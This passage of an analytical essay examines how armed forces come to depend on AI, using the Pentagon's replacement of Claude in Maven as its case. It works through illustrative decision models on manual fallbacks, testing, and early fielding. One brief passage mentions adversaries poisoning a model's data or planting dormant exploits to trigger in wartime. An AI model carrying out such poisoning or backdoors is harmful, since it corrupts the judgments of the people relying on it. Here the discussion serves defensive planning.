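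On October 5 the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, a statement it also gave to MeriTalk for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. But Michael's wording in November left room for some use outside war. When a CNBC interviewer asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's repost of the exchange, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

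The replacement therefore took about 220 days by the department's account, nearly six times as long as the 38 days of strikes in Epic Fury. If Claude had become unavailable on the first day of the war, the force would probably have fought the whole campaign before replacing it everywhere. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the BBC that the delay shows these tools "are not just plug and play". But the department might have moved faster in an emergency, since it had little reason to interrupt a working system during a war. The delay is also weak evidence about the modular designs that Hegseth ordered in January, because the military had integrated Claude before then.

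Claude kept running while the department replaced it, so analysts never had to manage a sudden loss. The closest thing to evidence of how they would have coped is a secondhand report on the website Circlo that some staff went back to processing large datasets by hand in Excel. If this is right, those staff could still do the work, but the report gives no figures for how much slower or less accurate they were.

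Changing models also risks errors that operators don't notice. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes how operators learn through trial and error which of Claude's outputs need a second look. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The heaviest users would be the most exposed because they had built the most elaborate workflows around Claude, while an analyst who had always worked by hand would have no checking habits to unlearn.

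The new models may have been better overall. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He gave no measurements, but even a large improvement could have come with more errors in the first weeks.

### Several suppliers, one way of working

Michael now calls relying on one model a mistake and proposes having several. This addresses the worry he described after the Venezuela raid, at least if units can switch between models during an operation. His example in September, however, was a single model that falls behind its competitors. A force could solve that problem by changing suppliers once a year, but this would not help if a model failed during a battle.

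Extra suppliers reduce dependence on any one company but not on AI. If the targeting cell's five analysts can choose among three models, they are much less likely to lose all AI support in a contract dispute. But they get no more practice working by hand, and the models still share a sensor feed that an enemy can corrupt.

US allies may also depend on Maven, since the BBC reports that some of them share intelligence with the United States through it. The report does not name these allies or describe how they would share intelligence if Maven failed. Those with older channels still open would lose some speed, but any that had closed them might have to send officers to deliver the intelligence on hard drives.

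American records also can't show how dependent Chinese forces are becoming on AI. Chinese strategy documents would have the same limitation as Hegseth's memorandum, because they set out what leaders want rather than what units can still do by hand. China's dependence affects the balance between the two sides. If both had reorganized around AI and both lost it, their reversion losses might roughly cancel out, whereas a force that lost its AI against an opponent with well-practised manual staffs would suffer the whole disadvantage.

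## What dependence does to the decision to field early

The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that Hegseth ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment, and that the Navy's AI strategy repeats this judgment. A planner worried about dependence can make a similar comparison by assigning values to the three outcomes that define a reversion loss. The values used here are illustrative, so they can show which quantities matter most but not what a particular force should do.

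### When reorganizing pays

Suppose a baseline force scores 50 points on a scale of fighting power. If it reorganizes fully around an AI system, it scores 80 while the system works and 10 if the enemy defeats it. The gain, G, is 30 points and the reversion loss, L, is 40. With a defeat probability of p, the average benefit over the baseline is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive when p is below G/(G + L), which here is 30/70, or 0.43. The force should reorganize only if it thinks the enemy has less than a 43 percent chance of defeating the system.

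The force could instead adopt the AI but keep practised analysts as a fallback. Their salaries and drills lower the force's score to 75 while the AI works, but it scores 40 if the AI is defeated.

| Force | AI works | AI defeated | G | L | Reorganizing pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 50 | – | – | – |
| Fully reorganized | 80 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 0.43 |
| Reorganized with a fallback | 75 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 0.71 |

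Full reorganization beats the fallback version only if 30 − 70p is greater than 25 − 35p, which means p must be below 1/7. The fallback scores five points lower when the AI works and 30 points higher when the AI is defeated, so it is worth keeping unless the AI is more than six times as likely to work as to be defeated.

These figures hold only if the force notices the defeat. If half of all defeats go unnoticed and the fallback doesn't help in those, then with a fallback the average loss rises from 10 to 25 and the threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.5.

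The gain may also be smaller than its promoters expect. In *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung recall the claim that laser-guided weapons in the 1991 Gulf War needed one bomb per target. Government auditors found that destroying a target took an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions. If the gain from full reorganization were 15 points instead of 30, the threshold would fall from 0.43 to 0.27.

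### What a test is worth

A test helps a decision only if its result could change what the force does. Ferry, Crookston and Ahmed (2024), in *Adaptive Test & Evaluation via Bayesian Decision Theory*, give the example of a system that costs $400 million to build and has an even chance of being worth $1 billion or nothing. Building it untested is worth $100 million on average. If a $20 million test could settle the question first, the buyer would build the system only if it were good, and the average value would rise to $280 million (an even chance of a $600 million gain, minus the price of the test). But if officials will accept the system whatever the result, Ferry and colleagues say, it makes sense to stop testing.

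The same reasoning applies when a force doesn't know how easily an enemy could defeat its AI. Suppose there is a 60% chance that p is 0.2 and a 40% chance that it is 0.8. The average is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. Full reorganization is then worth 30 − 70 × 0.44 = −0.8, and the fallback version is worth 25 − 35 × 0.44 = 9.6.

| Choice | If p is 0.2 | If p is 0.8 | Average without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
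| Stay with the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reorganize fully | 16 | −26 | −0.8 |
| Reorganize with a fallback | 18 | −3 | 9.6 |

If full reorganization is the only alternative to the baseline, a force without a test should stay as it is and gain nothing. A perfect test would let it reorganize only when p is 0.2, which is worth 0.6 × 16 = 9.6, so the test adds 9.6 points. (It is a coincidence that the fallback version is also worth 9.6.)

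If the fallback version is available, the force can gain 9.6 points without any test. A perfect test raises this to 0.6 × 18 = 10.8, adding only 1.2, because a force that can cope with losing its AI has less need to predict whether it will.

A test that is right 80 percent of the time still adds 5.6 points if full reorganization is the only option. It adds nothing if the fallback version is available, because the force would adopt that version whatever the result. Even after a bad result, there is a 27 percent chance that p is 0.2, and the fallback version is worth 2.7 points on average. A testing office with few staff should therefore concentrate on programs that plan to remove the fallback.

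It should also measure the defeat probability, p. Ferry (2023), in *Experimental Design for Operational Utility*, observes that rough knowledge of an important characteristic can be more useful than precise knowledge of an unimportant one. The force needs to know whether p is closer to 0.1 or 0.5, and a precise accuracy score from an undisturbed test range is little help in estimating that. Courtney warns that the Pentagon could field systems that are "operationally competent yet adversarially fragile", because its rules don't require a phase of testing against deliberate attack. A system could therefore pass every required test before anyone had estimated its defeat probability.

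### What a year's delay costs

The main drawback of a test may be the time it takes. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of war each year, and the force keeps its old methods during a year of testing. If war comes in that year, the force misses the 9.6 points that the fallback version would have added. The expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × 9.6 = 0.48 points.

The test helps only if war comes after the test year. There is a 95 percent chance of no war during the test year and a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one in the following ten years. The chance that the force uses what it learned is therefore 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, and the expected gain from testing is 1.2 × 0.38 = 0.46.

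So waiting and fielding at once are almost equally good. If the yearly chance of war were 10 percent, fielding at once would be clearly better, since the delay would lose 0.96 and the test would add only 0.70. At 1 percent, waiting would be slightly better. But if full reorganization is the only option, waiting is clearly right. The test then adds 9.6 × 0.38 = 3.7, and the delay loses nothing because the untested system was not worth adopting.

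A force loses less by waiting for a shorter test. Courtney proposes clearing low-risk office AI in 72 hours and mission-support tools such as intelligence aids in 15 days, and reserving the full process for targeting and weapons. The force in the example would lose only about 0.02 from a 15-day delay. Steckler reports that Ukraine has cut its testing and approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Two weeks may be enough to find out whether jamming stops a drone, but not whether analysts lose their skills over a year.

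Testers often find faults that developers can fix, which makes a test more valuable than the example suggests. *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, examined 115 programs that had slipped by six months or more. In 87 of them, testing had revealed a performance problem that needed fixing. Problems in conducting the tests contributed to delays in only 26, and were never the sole cause. The office had an interest in defending its work, but a report by Congress's auditors, GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), similarly found that the office's oversight had caused only limited increases in cost and schedule. Both reports predate the current AI programs.

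Suppose the year of testing leaves enough time to repair a bad system and lower its p from 0.8 to 0.4. The fallback version of the repaired system is then worth 25 − 35 × 0.4 = 11 points instead of nothing. This raises the value of the test from 1.2 to 5.6 points, or about 2.1 after allowing for the chance of war, which easily justifies the 0.48 points lost to the delay. In practice, repairs can take much longer than a year, since the delays in the 2014 study ran from six months to 15 years.

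### An enemy who responds to dependence

So far p has been the same for both versions of the force, but an enemy gains more by attacking the one that depends more on its AI. Defeating the system takes the fully reorganized force from 80 points to 10, a drop of 70, but takes the force with a fallback only from 75 to 40, a drop of 35. The enemy therefore has a reason to spend more on attacking the fully reorganized force.

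Suppose p starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.005 for each point of reversion loss.

| Version | Defeat probability | Benefit over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reorganized | 0.2 + 0.005 × 40 = 0.40 | 30 − 70 × 0.40 = 2 |
| With a fallback | 0.2 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.25 | 25 − 35 × 0.25 = 16.25 |

If p had stayed at 0.2, the fully reorganized force would have been worth 16 and the other version 18. The enemy's response lowers the value of the fully reorganized force by 14 points and that of the other by less than two. If p rose by 0.006 per point instead of 0.005, the fully reorganized force would do worse on average than the baseline.

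Much of this response could happen before a war. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes how an adversary could poison the data behind a model, or plant software exploits in peacetime and activate them once fighting starts. Defenders may struggle to keep up. Courtney quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as finding that attacks on AI are currently more numerous and powerful than the available defenses.

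An enemy's response can also be easy. Abou-Elias and Hartung give the example of the "electronic battlefield", the surveillance and targeting technology that American generals expected to transform the Vietnam War. The Viet Cong responded with fairly simple countermeasures. If an AI system is that easy to defeat, an enemy will probably prepare to defeat it whether or not the force has a fallback, and p will be similar for both versions. The fallback is then still worth keeping whenever p is above 1/7, but it does nothing to discourage the attack.

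An enemy also can't respond to dependence that it doesn't know about. A force could let rivals watch it fight well in exercises with its AI switched off, which would give them less reason to invest in an attack or to strike first in a crisis, Schneider's main worry.

### Fielding early without reorganizing early

A force can give its units AI software this year without cutting its analysts this year. Fielding early and reorganizing early are separate decisions, and most of the danger comes from reorganizing early. The table illustrates this by assuming that the force in the example can test the AI while using it. It applies the same 5 percent yearly chance of war to a first year and the ten years after it, and uses the average p of 0.44 until a test result arrives.

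| Plan | First year | Next ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganize fully at once, without a test | −0.04 | −0.30 | −0.34 |
| Test for a year, then decide about the fallback version | 0 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| Adopt the fallback version at once, without a test | 0.48 | 3.66 | 4.14 |
| Adopt the fallback version at once, test it, then keep or undo it | 0.48 | 4.12 | 4.60 |

Under the best plan, the force fields the AI as early as it would under the fastest plan. It also gets the full benefit of the test, provided it can undo the change after a bad result. If the force has kept a fallback, undoing the change mostly means bringing back a few people and some old procedures. A force that had dismissed its analysts might be unable to act on a bad result.

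Armed forces already field equipment before they formally commit to it. DOT&E's study lists the MQ-9 Reaper drone, whose full-rate production decision slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries. The Army also kept buying its newer Patriot missiles in two-year batches after a 2002 test showed that the system did not meet all its requirements. This practice is not necessarily safe, as Patriot later shot down friendly aircraft. Crews need procedures that account for the shortcomings found in testing.

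Reorganization can go wrong even when the equipment is familiar, as it did with the Army's Shadow drone. According to Steckler, infantry brigades had used the drone as a scout for years, and a former operator says they considered it a "valued asset". The Army then moved it to aviation units to work with Apache attack helicopters, a job it was not built for. It took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apaches could handle. The same operator says that aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

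The best objection to separating the two decisions is that software may achieve little unless people change how they work. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, credit the combination of new software and new ways of working for the success of a program to modernize military operations centers. The program had a basic working version after 18 months and spread worldwide six months later. Plumb used to run the office that led the program, so she is partly judging her own work, but the general point is plausible.

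However, a force can change how it works without removing everyone who knows the old way. The fallback version in the example already includes new procedures. Even if keeping the old staff gets in the way more than expected and reduces the gain from 25 points to 15, this version is still worth 15 − 25 × 0.44 = 4 points at the average p of 0.44, compared with −0.8 for full reorganization. Full reorganization is better only if p is below one third.

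### What users can learn only by using AI

Advocates of speed argue that a force learns how to use AI mainly by using it. In his memorandum, Hegseth calls for putting AI in operators' hands, collecting feedback "within days not years" and releasing updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Grossman and Goldman add that a working model in the field is worth more than a better one in the lab, and that nothing can replace battle as a test. If a year of use adds one point to the gain in every later year, the force in the example would lose roughly another 0.2 points by waiting a year, which is enough to make fielding at once clearly better than waiting for the test.

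This is a good reason to field AI early, especially when users can easily abandon it. A Ukrainian soldier, asked by Steckler about equipment that fails at the front, answered, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." He can do this because Ukraine's drones are cheap and he has others. Marines in Vietnam had no such choice when the military rushed the M-16 rifle into service and it often failed. Under the definitions used here, the marines depended on their rifles, while the soldier only uses his drones. Like the soldier, analysts with a fallback can learn from bad software.

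Users in peacetime also learn mostly how a system behaves when nobody is attacking it. The Pentagon fielded Switchblade attack drones quickly through Replicator, a program to speed up the supply of autonomous weapons. Steckler reports that the drones' initial testing had been too limited to prepare them for electronic warfare in Ukraine, where they performed poorly. An American unit could use the same drones at home for years without discovering this weakness, unless someone jammed them on purpose.

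### Rivals that adopt faster

A slower force may also fall behind its rivals. Plumb and Horowitz argue that adoption, not invention, will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) describes the American gap as institutional rather than technological, and argues that having fewer resources has pushed adversaries into choices that make their weapons more lethal. Some earlier military technologies spent years in limited trials, but according to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*, analysts see a strategic edge in moving an algorithm from the lab to the battlefield in months.

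A force that delays adopting AI can't make up the lost time once a war has started. Steckler cites the F-16 fighters that the United States agreed to send Ukraine in May 2023. The first did not arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. If a country at war needs well over a year to absorb a proven aircraft, a peacetime army shouldn't expect to absorb AI in the first weeks of a conflict.

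This argument is strong for anything that takes a long time to build, such as drone factories, training courses and new doctrine. But experienced analysts also take years to replace. An army that dismissed them before a war could not rebuild its manual staff in the first weeks, just as it could not learn to use AI in that time. The long lead time is therefore a reason both to start adopting AI now and to keep the manual staff as a fallback.

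The advantage from a new system may not last long either. Grossman and Goldman describe how in 2024 Ukraine used AI to guide drones through the last part of their flight, so that Russian jamming could not stop them. In 2025 Russia regained the advantage without having to defeat Ukraine's AI, by using drones controlled through fiber-optic cables, which jamming can't affect. If an advantage lasts only a year, a one-year delay can waste all of it, which favors fielding quickly. But a one-year advantage is a poor reason to dismiss people whom the force would need ten years to replace.

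### A baseline force that would lose anyway

Average scores can be misleading if a war ends in either victory or defeat. A baseline force that is certain to lose has little to protect, so gambling on AI may be right even when the defeat probability is high. Suppose a force wins if it scores more points than its enemy, and p is 0.44.

| Enemy's score | Baseline wins | Fully reorganized force wins | Force with a fallback wins |
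|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Always | 56 percent of the time | Always |
| 60 | Never | 56 percent of the time | 56 percent of the time |
| 78 | Never | 56 percent of the time | Never |

Against an enemy that scores 60, either version is better than the baseline, even if p is 0.9. The threshold of 0.43 no longer applies, and the advocates of speed are right that the baseline force is a poor standard of safety.

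This rarely justifies giving up the fallback, though. The enemy has to score between 75 and 80 for a fully reorganized force to win a war that a force with a fallback would lose. If the enemy scores between 10 and 40, the fully reorganized force loses whenever its AI is defeated, while the force with a fallback still wins. A planner who doesn't know how strong the enemy will be should worry more about the wider range.

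The margin of defeat matters to some extent. A force that loses narrowly may save more of its soldiers, hold more ground and negotiate a better ceasefire than one that collapses when its software fails.

### Manual methods that are too slow

A manual fallback is useless if people can't do the work in time. Modern War Institute's *Fighting for Seconds* predicts that commanders will have only seconds to make decisions they once had much longer to consider. If missiles arrive faster than a crew can assess them by hand, keeping the crew in practice costs money and prevents almost no losses.

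In such cases, however, the baseline force can't do the task well either. If manual crews would stop hardly any of the missiles, a force whose automated defense fails does only slightly worse than they would, and L is small. Full reorganization is then the right choice, and any backup should also be automated. The force could still suffer a large loss if it had given up another protection because it trusted the AI. If the automated defense failed, an air base that had stopped building shelters would be worse off than one that had never had the defense.

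Targeting is less clear-cut. Steckler cites an official from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000, which makes the original rate look far too slow.

But American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. A process that handled nearly 100 a day could have supplied more than a quarter of those strikes. The comparison is rough, because processing a target and striking it are different steps, and some targets may have been listed before the war. Steckler notes that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success. A slower cell that picked the most important targets might therefore lose less than one would estimate from the raw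 numbers.

Old methods can be too slow to defend a ship against missiles but still useful for choosing which bridges to strike tomorrow. A force should decide task by task, comparing how quickly people can do the work with how long the result remains useful.

### Who pays for the fallback

A commander may cut even a well-designed fallback, because its drawback is visible every year and its benefit almost never is. In the example, the force gives up five points while the AI works. A commander who serves for three years has a 14 percent chance of seeing a war and, with p at 0.44, only a 6 percent chance of needing the fallback. If he cuts it, he will probably look efficient and escape the consequences.

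Political support also depends partly on jobs. Steckler reports that members of Congress from both parties lobbied for years to keep the troubled Littoral Combat Ship in production because thousands of manufacturing jobs depended on it. Having ten analysts work by hand one day a week supports no manufacturing jobs, so members have less reason to defend it. Testing is vulnerable for similar reasons. According to Steckler, the order that shrank the Pentagon's testing office also cut the office's budget by 80 percent.

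A force that expects to lose its fallback should count on less benefit from adopting the AI. If there is an even chance that someone will cut the fallback before a war, the value of the fallback version falls from 9.6 to about 4.4, halfway between 9.6 and −0.8. Fielding early is still better than staying with the baseline, but an enemy who expected the cut might wait for it and prepare a larger attack.

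Sometimes the staff will shrink whether or not the AI arrives. Plumb and Horowitz warn that the Pentagon could end up with too few people for its old methods and without the AI it needs for new ones. If the cuts would happen anyway, a baseline force with the same budget would lose those people too, so AI did not cause the loss. Adopting AI quickly then makes more sense. But this argument fails if officials are cutting staff because they expect AI to replace those people.

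Congress could protect the fallback by writing it into law, which would put it beyond the reach of the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. A program could also be required to report what its users achieve with the AI switched off alongside its usage figures, which would reveal a neglected fallback before a war. Such a rule might also speed up adoption. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that operators refuse AI they don't trust and that properly funded testing would encourage them to use it. Steckler describes a warship's captain who put off installing an AI update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis because he was unsure about using it in combat. He might have installed it sooner if his crew had already practised fighting without it.
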